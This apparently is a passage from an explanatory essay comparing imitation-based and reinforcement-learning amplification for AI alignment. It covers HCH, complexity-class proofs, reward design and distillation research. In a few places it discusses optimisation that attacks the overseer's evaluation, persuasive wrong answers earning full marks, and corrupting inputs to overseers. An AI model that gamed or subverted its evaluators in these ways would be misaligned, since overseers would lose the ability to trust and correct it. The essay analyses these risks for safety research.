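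Hubinger called this a good point but still thought that an HCH made of actual people given careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. He also still preferred to discuss HCH for a specific overseer rather than a specific level of competence, because nobody knows what strange things the people would have to do to reach a given level.

Dai's objection seems right, and it also affects the comparison with RL. An HCH of people who never search may well be safer than RL with no restrictions, but some of that safety could come from doing less. A fair test would compare a restricted imitation system with an RL system restricted until it can do only the same tasks. Nobody in the exchange made that comparison, and it isn't obvious how to make it.

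### Which tasks need the search?

How much is lost under a ban depends on its wording. Alex Zhu's post *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* retells a puzzle that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan once solved. The houses on a street are numbered from 1 to n, and the numbers below x add up to the same total as the numbers above it. The street has more than 50 but fewer than 500 houses, and the task is to find n and x.

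The two totals are equal when x² = n(n + 1)/2. A tree of people can give each of the 449 possible values of n to a different person, who checks whether n(n + 1)/2 is a perfect square. One of them reports that n is 288 and x is 204. This is a search, and people who knew no other method would need it to find the answer. But each person checks by arithmetic, so a wrong value can't pass by sounding convincing. Saunders's wording would allow this search, because it forbids only a search for the text with the most approval.

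Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction, a fraction nested inside further fractions, which gave the two numbers and also covered the whole class of such problems. The condition can be rewritten as (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1, and cutting off the continued fraction for √2 at every second stage gives the solutions 3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408 and so on. The fraction 577/408 gives 2n + 1 = 577 and 2x = 408, which is the street with 288 houses. Ramanujan said he knew the answer was a continued fraction the minute he heard the problem, and then asked himself which one.

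Zhu asked whether HCH could match an AI theorem-prover that reasoned as Ramanujan did. He thought explicit verbal reasoning could check Ramanujan's results, since mathematicians have verified most of them. But he had no idea why it should reproduce the intuitions behind them, and he knew of no mathematician since who had reasoned in the same style. The street puzzle is a poor example of the difficulty, because the method for solving equations of this form is now standard and a set of instructions could include it. The harder cases are among the nearly 3,900 results, mostly identities and equations, that Ramanujan compiled.

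Even there, the narrower ban need not reduce what can be achieved. If a result has a proof, a tree of people can go through candidate proofs and check each one line by line. This would take absurdly long, but Saunders's claim sets no limit on work, and the check doesn't depend on the overseer's approval. The ban does rule out search in which her judgement is the only test, as it is when designing a transit system or finding an illuminating explanation.

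Christiano thought that a tree could simulate a stroke of creative insight by brute-force search, perhaps over the kinds of suggestions people make. He granted that such powerful optimisation might find something that attacks the evaluation process. He thought success would then depend on whether amplification could build an evaluator secure enough to withstand such attacks. A critic replied that a search guided by rules of thumb can check for danger as it goes, which makes it less likely to consider dangerous proposals at all, and that brute-force search loses this protection.

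Saunders worried most about the search for better ways to break problems down. He wasn't sure how imitation amplification without an approval-based search could find better strategies than people already use.

Multiplication shows when searching for the best-rated answer can differ from imitation. The school method splits 47 × 32 into four small products: 4 × 3, 4 × 2, 7 × 3 and 7 × 2. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba found a way to do it with three. His method computes 4 × 3 = 12, 7 × 2 = 14 and (4 + 7) × (3 + 2) = 55, then subtracts 12 and 14 from 55 to get 29. The result is 12 hundreds, 29 tens and 14 units, or 1,504. A model that imitates people who use the school method will keep using four products, but one that earns a higher rating for using fewer might find Karatsuba's method.

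With no limit on computation, however, the school method works just as well, because it gets every product right and only takes more work. A better decomposition makes a new task possible only if every decomposition people know fails completely at that task. Besides, Karatsuba didn't find his method by going through every possible text. People in the tree could do mathematical research too, if it can be divided into pieces short enough for each of them.

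A different safety measure makes search harder to give up. In an earlier post, *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), Saunders described Christiano's idea of protecting overseers from corrupting inputs, such as blackmail or a misleading philosophical argument, by letting each see only a tiny piece of the problem. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably unsafe, which Saunders calculated to be about 10 and 38 words of typical English. With only 10⁸ possible inputs, one could record the overseer's response to each in a table and replace her with it.

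An overseer who sees ten words at a time can't use the skill a translator brings to a whole sentence. Saunders thought the tree might recover some of the lost performance by searching over a space of solutions. So designers may have to either allow search or let each overseer see more, which increases the risk that one of them is corrupted. Dai couldn't see how overseers with such a narrow view would do complex tasks without running arbitrary programs. Hubinger thought the wide view was necessary and doubted that the narrow one could do very much.

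### One overseer, or any instructions

Dai, Shah and Hubinger are right about a particular overseer with fixed habits, however much computation there is. Saunders doesn't dispute this in his reply. He was asking what a system can do if its designers are free to choose how the overseer works, and he is right about that, because they can tell her to search. Hubinger prefers to discuss HCH for a specific overseer, which means asking what the system can do when her habits are fixed.

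The freedom to choose any instructions needs a limit, though, or the second question becomes too easy. If any possible manual counts, it could list the answers to every question in a finite task or describe a decomposition that nobody has discovered yet, and a ban on searching would take away very little capability. The comparison is more useful if it admits only instructions that people could write without already having the answers. "Try everything and give the answer you rate highest" is remarkable by that standard, because anyone can write it while knowing nothing about the task. Designers who forbid it have to supply the missing knowledge themselves or rely on the tree to produce it.

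Saunders once described how a team of safety researchers might write a manual on breaking questions down and test it on the people who will use it, until the team understands what answers they produce. He thought this preparation, rather than the good intentions of the people in the tree, might keep the system from handing control to some unsafe computation. Rules about searching would also belong in the manual.

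The two versions still differ when the overseer follows a rule against searching. In imitation amplification, the model then copies answers that no search produced, but in RL amplification, the training still looks for the answer she rates highest. Dai's cautious overseer therefore passes her caution on to the model only through imitation, and designers of the RL version have to limit which answers the model can give, as with Saunders's library of sentences.

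Saunders would have used imitation wherever a decomposition solves the problem without search, and approval only where needed. According to Dai, Saunders also said in a 2019 email discussion that the RL version was easier to test with people, partly because of the size of the trees that tasks require. By then Christiano and Ought, a research organisation that ran such experiments, had moved from imitation to RL amplification. Christiano's main reason was that an amplified overseer may become too capable for the model to copy.

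## What the complexity-theory proofs show

Complexity theory studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. It offers one way to keep the free choice of instructions from making the comparison trivial. Its standard problems are yes-or-no questions about inputs of every length, such as whether a given number is prime, and one finite set of instructions has to cover them all. The instructions can't list the answers, because there are infinitely many, but they can still contain a method that nobody has discovered, so part of the difficulty remains.

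Geoffrey Irving and his co-authors, who proposed debate in 2018, used complexity theory to estimate how much a human judge could gain from debate. Hubinger extended the approach to both kinds of amplification in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020).

### What counts as reaching a class

Four classes of problem matter for the comparison, with n standing for the length of the input:

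- **P** contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Checking whether a list is in alphabetical order is one.
- **PSPACE** contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. An example is deciding who wins a board game with perfect play, if the game always ends after a polynomial number of moves.
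- **EXP** contains those it can solve in a number of steps no greater than 2 raised to a polynomial in n. An example is whether a program stops within a given number of steps, where the number is written in ordinary digits.
- **R** contains every problem that some program can solve in finite time, with no limit on time or memory.

Each class contains the ones before it. Computer scientists have proved that EXP is strictly larger than P, and R strictly larger than EXP.

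Hubinger models the overseer as a polynomial-time algorithm, so on its own it can solve exactly the problems in P. The models serve as what theorists call oracles. They can be as powerful as they need to be, and the overseer gets their answers without doing their computation.

A training scheme "accesses" a class of problems if, for every problem in it, the overseer has some strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly. "Some strategy" corresponds to Saunders's freedom to instruct the overseer. Requiring correct answers from every optimal model is demanding, because a strategy fails if two models tie for the best score and one of them is wrong. The overseer must be justified in trusting the answers, given that training has reached its optimum, but she doesn't have to be able to check them.

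In this setting, a perfect imitator of an overseer working without helpers can solve only problems in P. But the overseer may be able to check a solution she couldn't have found, such as a correctly completed sudoku on a very large grid. If she rates a correct grid 1, the reply "there is no solution" 0.5 and anything else 0, the optimal RL model solves the puzzle whenever it can be solved. Problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time form the class NP, so unless P equals NP, RL can solve problems that imitation can't, even before amplification.

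### Simulating a computer one step per question

Imitation can do much more with helpers. Hubinger averages the usual imitation loss, −log p, over a distribution that gives every question nonzero probability. The averaged loss is zero only if M = Amp(M), the condition that leads to HCH.

In the proof, the overseer simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a head positioned over one of them, and a finite number of internal states. At each step, a fixed rule determines what to write, which way to move and which state comes next, based on the current state and the symbol under the head.

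Suppose the machine has to decide whether a string contains an even number of 1s. It starts in the state Even, changes state whenever it reads a 1, and accepts if it is in Even when it reaches a blank cell. Each overseer receives the whole position of the machine, carries out one step, and asks the model about the resulting position. For the string 101, the questions are:

| Overseer | State | Left of head | Under head | Right of head | Step |
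|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Even | nothing | 1 | 01 | Change to Odd, move right |
| 2 | Odd | 1 | 0 | 1 | Stay in Odd, move right |
| 3 | Odd | 10 | 1 | nothing | Change to Even, move right |
| 4 | Even | 101 | blank | nothing | Accept |

The fourth overseer answers "accept", and the other three pass that answer back.

The same strategy works for any machine that always halts. If the machine is about to stop, the overseer can see the result without help. If the model is right about every position k steps from the end, then an overseer given a position k + 1 steps from the end can get the right answer by taking one step and asking the model about the next position. The model must therefore be right about every position from which the machine halts.

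Each overseer asks only one question, so the "tree" is a chain, and it can be very long. A machine with 10 states, 20 cells and two symbols has 10 × 20 × 2²⁰ possible positions, or about 210 million. A halting machine never returns to an earlier position, since it would then loop forever, but it might pass through a large share of those positions. No question has to describe more than 20 cells. In general, a machine with polynomial memory may run for exponentially many steps while each overseer does a polynomial amount of work, so imitation amplification reaches all of PSPACE.

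### Asking for one fact at a time

This strategy fails if the tape becomes exponentially long, because the overseer can no longer read the whole position. A commenter on Hubinger's post suggested asking only about single facts, such as whether a given cell holds a given symbol at a given time. Hubinger replied that he already had a proof of this kind and had understated what amplification could do. He published the improved result on 22 July 2020.

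His strategy uses two sorts of question:

- What state is the machine in at step i, and what symbol is under its head?
- At step i, what symbol is in the cell j places from the head?

To find the state at step i, the overseer asks for the state at step i − 1, the symbol under the head, and the symbols immediately to its left and right. She then applies the machine's rule to get the new state and the direction of movement, which determines the symbol the head reads next. To find a symbol further away, she asks how the head moved and what was in the same cell one step earlier. If the head has just written in that cell, she gives the new symbol. At step 0 she needs no help, because she knows how the machine starts.

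She also needs to know when to look for the verdict, so she calculates a number of steps within which the machine must have stopped and asks for its state after that many steps. This works even if the machine stopped much earlier, because it stays in its accepting or rejecting state.

A machine that runs for 10³⁰ steps might use 10³⁰ cells, too many for anyone to read. But the step number and the cell number each have at most 31 digits, and every answer is a state, a symbol, or both. This is why imitation amplification reaches EXP.

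The questions now branch, and many of them repeat. If every question goes to a new person, finding the state at step 10 can take 13,859 people, but they ask at most 121 different questions. Each further step multiplies the number of people by about 2.4. In Hubinger's setting this repetition adds no work, because an optimal model already has the answer to every question.

Pointers take the result further. In strong HCH, an extension of HCH, a question or answer can contain short references to texts of any length, and the overseer opens only the parts she needs. Hubinger stores the tape as two linked lists, one running in each direction from the head. Each step changes only the items next to the head, so the length of the tape no longer affects the overseer's work. She can then simulate any machine that always halts, and imitation amplification reaches R. Irving made a similar observation about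 a form of debate with pointers, where the debaters do unbounded work in the background while the judge's work stays within a fixed polynomial. However, no physical computer has unlimited memory, and pointers need more digits as the memory grows.

### How RL amplification inherits the result

Hubinger's proof for RL amplification is very short. The overseer works out what she would have answered, using the same strategy as before, and then rates the model's answer by how close it comes to hers. If d measures the distance between two answers, the rating is

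−d(M(q), H(q, M)),

where M(q) is the model's answer to question q and H(q, M) is the overseer's answer with the model's help. The highest possible rating is zero, which the model earns only by giving her answer exactly. The optimal model is therefore the same as in imitation amplification, and RL amplification reaches EXP too. The overseer must be able to calculate the distance in polynomial time, but this is easy when the answers are only states and symbols.

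The same proof method applies to recursive reward modelling. In that scheme, people give ratings with the help of trained agents, a reward model learns from those ratings, and another agent learns to maximise the predicted rating. Its inventors had already proved that it can solve problems in NP. In Hubinger's proof, the overseer rewards answers for being close to her own, which lets recursive reward modelling reach the same complexity class as amplification.

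In each proof, the optimal model only gives answers that the overseer would have written, so the proof doesn't use RL's distinctive ability to find better ones. The proofs show that RL amplification can do at least as much as this kind of imitation, but they don't show whether a more natural rating would let RL do more.

Hubinger's list places imitation with pointers at R but has no entry for RL with pointers. This looks like an omission rather than a difference between the methods. In his pointer proof, the overseers pass back only "accept" or "reject". An overseer could immediately compare her answer with the model's, so the same reward should let RL with pointers reach R as well.

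In a reply to Dai, Saunders described the reverse direction of his argument using a simpler reward, in which the model gets 1 for doing what the amplified overseer demonstrated and 0 for anything else. The demonstration may come from a limited search that she considers safe. An overseer who rates answers this way can therefore pass on her caution through RL too.

Researchers have used almost the same reward in ordinary RL problems. *SQIL*, a method for learning from demonstrations, gives an agent a reward of +1 for taking the demonstrated action in a demonstrated state and 0 for everything else. Because later rewards count too, an agent that has strayed has a reason to return to states the demonstrator visited. That incentive doesn't carry over well to written answers, since a model can't take back a wrong word. But a reward for each matching word would still give partial credit, while Saunders's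 reward is zero unless the whole answer matches.

### When rewarding a match is not the same as copying

In Hubinger's proof, the overseer is an algorithm that computes its own answer independently of the model's. A human overseer may be influenced by the model's answer. Suppose she would have estimated the cost of a bridge at £41 million, but the model answers £47 million and gives a plausible reason. If she reads that before making her own estimate, she may also arrive at £47 million and score the model's answer as a perfect match.

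This damages the proof even if £41 million would also earn full marks. Two models are then optimal, one that gives the answer she would have reached alone and one that gives the answer that persuaded her. The definition of access requires every optimal model to be correct, so one persuasive wrong answer violates it.

She could avoid the problem by writing down her answer before seeing the model's and having a program compare the two. But then nobody evaluates the model's answer, so by Hubinger's criterion the revised scheme is imitation. The model may still learn through REINFORCE, but the overseer only supplies demonstrations.

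An overseer who answers at random causes a different problem. Suppose she answers X half the time, Y 30% of the time and Z 20% of the time. A model trained by ordinary imitation learns those proportions, because they minimise the average of −log p. Under a match reward, the model's average reward is a weighted average of her three probabilities, so it does best by always answering the most likely one, X. It then matches her half the time, whereas answering in her proportions would match her with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

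Training a model on a distance penalty can even teach it an answer that she never gives. If she answers 0 half the time and 10 half the time, the average squared distance is lowest at 5, so a model trained to minimize it would learn to answer 5.

This matters in tasks that need variety. Suppose an overseer checks a company's accounts by asking a helper to choose a page at random. A helper that imitates people perfectly will name a different page each time, but one rewarded for matching them learns to name whichever page people choose most often. Anyone who knows this can hide fraud on the other pages.

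Designers can fix this fault by putting random digits in the question and telling the overseer to use them to choose the page. New digits give a new page, but her answer to each version of the question is fixed, so a match reward teaches it correctly. Hubinger's proofs don't need this fix because the overseers in them always give the same answer to the same question.

### A lower bound and a possible upper bound

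Hubinger's list puts both versions at EXP, but this does not prove Saunders's claim because, as Hubinger warns, his proofs give only lower bounds. A scheme that reaches EXP might also solve problems outside it, so two schemes with the same lower bound could have different limits.

The list's entries can be misleading. At first it put both kinds of amplification at PSPACE and a proposal called market making at EXP. In market making, one model predicts what a person will conclude and another tries to change that prediction with arguments. A reader might have concluded that market making was more powerful. A few days or weeks later, changes to the proofs removed the difference, though the proposals themselves were the same.

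To show that the classes are equal, we also need an upper bound. What follows is an original sketch and not a published theorem. It makes two assumptions:

1. Every question and answer in the tree is at most m characters long, where m is a polynomial in the length of the original question.
2. No chain of questions leads back to where it began.

With an alphabet of 27 characters, there are roughly 27ᵐ possible questions. A computer can make a table with one row for each. It goes through the table repeatedly, filling in each row once it has the answers the overseer would need from her helpers. Since no questions are circular, each pass fills at least one new row until the table is complete.

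For imitation amplification, filling a row means running the overseer's strategy once and looking up her helpers' answers. This takes at most about 27ᵐ passes over 27ᵐ rows, times a polynomial for the overseer's own work. For RL amplification, the computer must also try every possible answer in each row, calculate the overseer's rating of each and keep the highest-rated one, which adds another factor of about 27ᵐ. If several answers tie, it can keep the first alphabetically, because a strategy that meets Hubinger's definition must give the right verdict whichever optimal model training produces.

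The totals are therefore around 27²ᵐ and 27³ᵐ, apart from the polynomial factors. Both are 2 raised to a polynomial, so a computer can reproduce either scheme in exponential time, and neither scheme can solve a problem outside EXP. Hubinger's EXP strategy satisfies both assumptions, since every question refers to an earlier step and fits within a polynomial length. If the sketch is right, both schemes solve exactly the problems in EXP under these assumptions.

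The class also hides a large difference in cost, because the extra factor of 27ᵐ makes no difference to membership of EXP.

Without the assumption about length, questions can grow without limit, and an overseer in the one-step-per-question chain can pass on a tape one cell longer than the one she received. Her work is still polynomial in the length of her own question. The chain could then simulate a machine with an unlimited tape and reach all of R without pointers, and RL amplification with a match reward would reach R too. Whether weak HCH, the kind without pointers, stops at EXP therefore depends on whether we measure the overseer's time against her own question or the original one.

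Circular questions cause a different problem. If the overseer asks the model the same question she received and gives the opposite answer, no model can satisfy M = Amp(M). If she repeats the model's answer, every model satisfies it for that question. A table with such rows can't be filled in order, and the ceiling might be higher for either scheme.

The upper bound agrees with Saunders's more direct comparison, in which imitation simulates RL by dividing the search among helpers, and RL simulates imitation by rewarding a match, provided that the overseer is consistent. These simulations are better support for the schemes being equally powerful than the matching entries in Hubinger's list, because they don't depend on knowing which complexity class either scheme reaches.

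### Literal results or an analogy?

Commenters on Hubinger's post discussed at length what such results could mean for real systems. One took the results literally and argued that we can't build the optimal models in these proposals, because they would solve problems outside P and we can't in practice build machines that do that. If the existing arguments for the safety of these proposals are about optimal models, he reasoned, they don't establish that anything we could build would be safe.

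The original argument assumed that P doesn't contain all of PSPACE. The improvement to EXP removes the need for that assumption, since EXP is provably larger than P. The argument still depends on what "can't build" means. Another commenter pointed out that ordinary computers run algorithms for problems outside P all the time, solving small cases but becoming hopelessly slow on large ones.

Shah read the results as an analogy in which the polynomial-time algorithm stands for a person and the larger class stands for what the person can do with help. On that reading, the commenter's premise becomes that we can't build machines that solve problems people can't, which is much less plausible. He also thought people plainly can't solve everything in P. He couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is in P, but he could solve any satisfiability problem (finding true-or-false values that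 satisfy a set of logical conditions) with fewer than ten clauses, even though the general problem is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest in NP. Complexity classes describe how work grows with input size, but a person's time and patience are fixed.

Shah still found proofs about optimal models worth having. He compared them to convergence proofs for deep RL, which give him more confidence in an algorithm even though real training never meets their assumptions. But he found Hubinger's proofs less compelling than the original one for debate. The debate proof treats an argument as a two-player game in which each side tries to expose the other's mistake, which is similar to why people expect debate to encourage honesty. Hubinger's proofs rely on simulating a Turing machine, which doesn't resemble how Shah expects amplification to work.

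Hubinger said he had assumed what he needed for the proofs, and that it was reasonable to treat the proofs as something like analogies for how powerful the proposals are in theory. He agreed that arguments about optimal models don't automatically apply to real ones. He didn't think this counted against the proposals, but he thought they also need guarantees that hold for models that aren't optimal.

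A more sceptical commenter saw no clear connection between complexity classes and real AI. He gave the example of an AI that writes the first good program for estimating a wind turbine's efficiency. The problem may have been in P all along, and people just hadn't found the algorithm. He also pointed out that a program that already contains a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can print it in constant time. In Hubinger's setting, a polynomial-time overseer gets such knowledge without having to discover it, because the definition requires only that some strategy exists.

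That objection seems to me the hardest to answer if we want to know what amplification could achieve. It matters less for the comparison between imitation and RL, because the overseer can use whatever knowledge we put in her strategy either to write her answer or to rate how close the model came. The reduction from one kind of training to the other therefore still makes sense, even though the class names may mean little for real people.

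Irving has since argued for a test of whether proofs like these are relevant to people. A result should still hold if everyone involved can consult a black box, a device that answers questions without revealing how it works. Human judgement is like a black box because we can ask a person whether an essay is clear, but we can't write out the computation that produces her answer. Some famous proofs fail the test, including the proof that one powerful but untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. That proof rewrites the problem as algebraic equations and evaluates them at values for which the black box has no meaningful answer. Debate between two competing provers doesn't need this rewriting, and its result still holds when a black box is added.

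Hubinger's PSPACE proof appears to pass as well. If the simulated machine consults the black box at some step, the overseer can consult it when she simulates that step, because the whole query is on the tape in front of her. The EXP proof needs queries to be limited to polynomial length, because a machine with an exponentially long tape could otherwise write a query too long for her to read. With that limit, she can ask for the query's symbols one by one and then put the query to the black box herself. The limit is natural when the black box represents a person, who can't read an exponentially long question either. Rewarding a match adds only a comparison between two answers, so RL amplification passes under the same condition.

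Later work on debate has counted resources more carefully. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras criticise the original framework for assuming that an honest debater can simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* treats human judgement as an oracle and counts how often a method must consult it. If people could correctly judge an AI's computation with some number of queries, however large, a suitable debate would need only a constant number. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls for impossibility results and for bounds on the errors of such methods.

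With the match reward, the overseer has to make every judgement needed for her own answer before she can rate the model's, so this kind of RL never saves her any judgements compared with imitation. Rating the model's answer directly might save her many, just as someone can check a completed sudoku without solving it first.

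## When the model cannot copy its overseer

All of these arguments assume that training can make the model a perfect copy of the overseer. Christiano thought amplification would eventually make that impossible. If each overseer asks the current model ten questions, then after six rounds one call has to replace about a million calls to the original model. But a network of fixed size does the same amount of arithmetic per word in every round. It can write out intermediate steps before answering, but unless there is a shortcut for everything the overseer does, she will eventually give answers that the network cannot reproduce, whatever its weights.

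This is more serious than the slow convergence Saunders expected when demonstrations are hard to reproduce, because it affects what the model ends up learning. A model that can't copy the overseer perfectly will learn the closest copy it can, as scored by the training measure, and that copy may be useless.

### A robot that can only stack blocks slowly

Christiano's Arbital essay *Against mimicry* discusses AI systems that predict what their user would do and then do it. He thinks their one great advantage is that they never do anything the user wouldn't do. He then gives an example where this guarantee fails, and where nobody would want it anyway.

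A person is training a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of her attempts she succeeds in about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks only by taking ten seconds, but it can fail in almost exactly the way she does. Compare a robot that always fails with one that always stacks slowly:

| | Stacks in 3 seconds | Stacks in 10 seconds | Pile collapses |
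|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Robot that always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot that always stacks slowly | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A common measure of the distance between two probability distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

Outcomes that P never produces add nothing to the sum. If P sometimes produces an outcome that Q never does, the divergence is infinite. The order matters, so there are two ways to compare a robot with a person. *Reverse KL* is KL(robot‖person), and *forward KL* is KL(person‖robot).

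For the robot that always fails, reverse KL is 1 × ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.00. For the robot that always stacks slowly, it is infinite, because the person never stacks slowly. The robot that always fails is therefore the better copy as measured by reverse KL. Forward KL is infinite for both robots, because neither ever stacks the blocks in three seconds, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

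Ordinary imitation minimises forward KL, but this does not avoid the problem when the model is a softmax, which gives every outcome some probability. Suppose each robot produces its usual outcome with probability 0.998 and each of the other two with probability 0.001. Forward KL is then 0.95 ln(0.95/0.001) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.998), or about 6.36, for the robot that usually fails. For the robot that usually stacks slowly, it is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.001) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.001), or about 6.71. The first term is the same for both because they are equally unlikely to stack fast. The second is lower for the failing robot because it matches the person's failures.

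Rating the results reverses the order. If the person gives fast stacking 1, slow stacking 0.9 and a collapse 0, the slow robot averages 0.9 and the failing robot averages 0.

Switching to RL doesn't solve the problem unless the reward changes too. Under the match reward that Saunders described to Dai, the failing robot gets 0.05 on average, because it does what the person did one time in twenty, and the slow robot gets 0. With this reward, RL can achieve the same results as imitation when a perfect copy is possible, but it also has the same problem as imitation when it isn't.

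One reader of the essay asked whether the robot's limitation was meant to be physical. Christiano had already suggested handling physical limitations by having the person demonstrate with the robot under remote control, so that she has its limits too. But a robot with suitable hands may still fail to learn the person's behaviour because its network is too small, it has too little data, or training has settled on a poor solution. Christiano said he mainly had in mind a model imitating an amplified agent.

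### Measuring closeness differently

The same reader suggested the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how different the outcomes are. To turn one distribution into the other, we move probability between outcomes and multiply each amount moved by the distance between the two outcomes. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total. Suppose fast and slow stacking are 0.1 apart, and a collapse is 1 away from either. The robot that always fails is then 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 away from the person. The one that always stacks slowly is only 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145 away, so the ranking is now sensible.

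The closest robot, however, is at a distance of 0.095 and stacks slowly 95% of the time but lets the pile collapse the other 5%. It reproduces the person's failures even though it could avoid them, while a robot trained on the ratings would stack slowly every time.

This also requires a measure of how serious each error is. With blocks, a delay is clearly less serious than a collapse. For written answers, the reader granted, there may be no good measure. A proof with one wrong sign matches a correct proof almost letter for letter, while a correct proof in different words looks completely different. Someone would have to judge which differences matter, and for hard questions that judge would have to be the amplified overseer.

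Christiano's response was to fall back on maximisation. The person could score how well the robot's actions reproduce the *intended* behaviour, and training could maximise that score. She intends to stack the blocks, so a robot that stacks them slowly would still score well. He called this the only response "we really understand at the moment", though he still wanted to find a way to repair direct imitation. Training still aims at imitation under this approach, but it depends on the rater's judgement, as RL amplification does.

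### An overseer who adapts to the learner

Dai proposed that an amplified overseer simplify its demonstrations for a limited model, as a teacher simplifies explanations for a child. The overseer might find the right level by trial and error, making the task harder until the model stops learning, then making it easier and trying another method. In the block example, the person would slow down and take ten seconds. The robot can copy that, so it no longer has to choose between two bad copies.

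Christiano had worked out a version of this idea as a game in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. A person, Hugh, and the model in training, Arthur, each attempt the same task, and another model, Eva, guesses whose attempt is whose. Arthur earns a point when she is wrong and loses one when she is right, while Eva's payoffs are the opposite. Hugh must always complete the task, but otherwise he tries to make his attempt look like Arthur's. If the task is stacking blocks, Eva can identify Arthur when he knocks them over, because Hugh never fails, and she can identify Hugh when he stacks faster than Arthur can. She can't tell them apart once both stack slowly.

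Arthur gets no reward in this game for results in the outside world. Hugh alone decides how to achieve them, which is why Christiano thought a carefully engineered catastrophe was much less likely than under direct maximisation. The drawback is that Arthur learns only what Christiano called the "intersection" of the two players' abilities. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection includes no way of moving. Hugh also has to understand how Eva tells him and Arthur apart, and Eva has to be able to recognise success. Christiano expected to need further rounds of amplification to bring the system up to Arthur's full ability, and was less certain that this would work than with ordinary approval.

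Developers of language models already use a simpler form of Dai's proposal, called progressive distillation, in which a student learns first from weaker teachers and later from stronger ones. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which a student of a given size performed better after learning from a weaker but better-suited teacher than from a stronger one. It also criticises existing schedules for choosing teachers by the stage of training and ignoring how hard each example is. Most of these methods choose among ready-made teachers, whereas Dai's overseer would have to change how she works, possibly separately for every kind of question.

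### Why Christiano and Ought moved to RL

Dai described the change in a comment on Hubinger's overview of safety proposals, which he thought might leave readers wondering about it. He drew mainly on the 2019 email discussion with Hubinger, Christiano and Saunders. According to Dai, Christiano thought that once the overseer became more capable than the model, getting as close as possible to HCH would produce good results only if "close" was defined in a rather sophisticated way. Dai replied with his proposal about teaching, but got no answer on that point.

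Saunders's practical reason was that the RL version was easier to test with people, both because of the size of the trees and because researchers could use human experts who knew the whole tree, as in Ought's experiments on reading comprehension. Presumably such an expert can stand in for the trained model. Someone who has read the whole text can propose an answer, and the participants then only have to evaluate it by following the few branches that matter. To test imitation, they would have to build the answer from the bottom up.

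This is a good reason to choose RL for experiments, but it is little evidence of what the two methods can eventually do. Saunders also thought the RL version could be outer aligned, though he admitted that he still needed to give the others a fuller argument.

### What happens when small models copy large ones

Machine-learning researchers study a related problem, the *capacity gap*, by training a smaller "student" model to copy a stronger "teacher". In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) used models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Improving the teacher didn't always improve the student's predictions of ordinary text, and eventually made them worse. In every case, a more capable teacher left a larger KL divergence, a measure of how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's.

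Busbridge and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference in learning capacity, which includes what a model can represent and how well training can find it. Size is only part of learning capacity, so a larger student would not necessarily close the gap. However, these students learned to predict text from the teacher's probabilities, which is quite different from copying an overseer's answers to hard questions.

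The evidence from reasoning tasks is more mixed. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, trained students on teachers' written reasoning. They first repeated an earlier set-up on five mathematics benchmarks and also reported the students' scores before training, which the earlier work had left out. In most configurations, students scored lower after copying the teacher than before.

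They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were at least 30 percentage points better than the students. When they compared a 14-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion-parameter one, copying consistently helped on 11 of these tasks. On eight of the 11, the smallest students learned more from the smaller teacher, but this advantage shrank or reversed as the students grew. When they compared teachers with short and long reasoning, only two of ten tasks had this pattern. If one teacher was much better than the other, its students usually did at least as well as the other's. These results come mostly from single runs on small test sets, but they suggest that the capacity gap is real and often smaller than the benefit of a better teacher, at least in one round of copying. Amplification would widen the difference between teacher and student with each round if the student stayed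 the same size.

*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) draws on critical studies of distillation to support the more general point that a student can move closer to its teacher without getting better at the task. Christiano makes the same complaint about closeness, though the robot is a more extreme case because its closest copy achieves nothing.

### When the student writes and the teacher scores

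A newer method, on-policy distillation, looks at first like a compromise between imitation and RL. The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates how probable each token was given the text before it. A token's reward is

log q(token) − log p(token),

where q is the teacher's probability and p the student's. The average of this reward over the student's own writing is minus the reverse KL, so maximising it brings the student as close as possible to the teacher by that measure. The algorithm is RL, but because the target is to match the teacher, it still belongs with imitation amplification.

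On-policy distillation works very well when the student can come close to matching its teacher. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the developers of the Qwen models, compares it with RL on an 8-billion-parameter student that had already trained on teachers' answers. RL raised the student's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. Distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from an AI company, describes a similar experiment in which about 150 training steps raised an 8-billion-parameter student's score from 60% to 70%.

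So RL has no general advantage over copying on real models, even ignoring the difference in the resources they need. When a good teacher is available, copying can produce a better student than RL does. But these comparisons started with a strong teacher that somebody had already trained, and RL may have helped make it strong.

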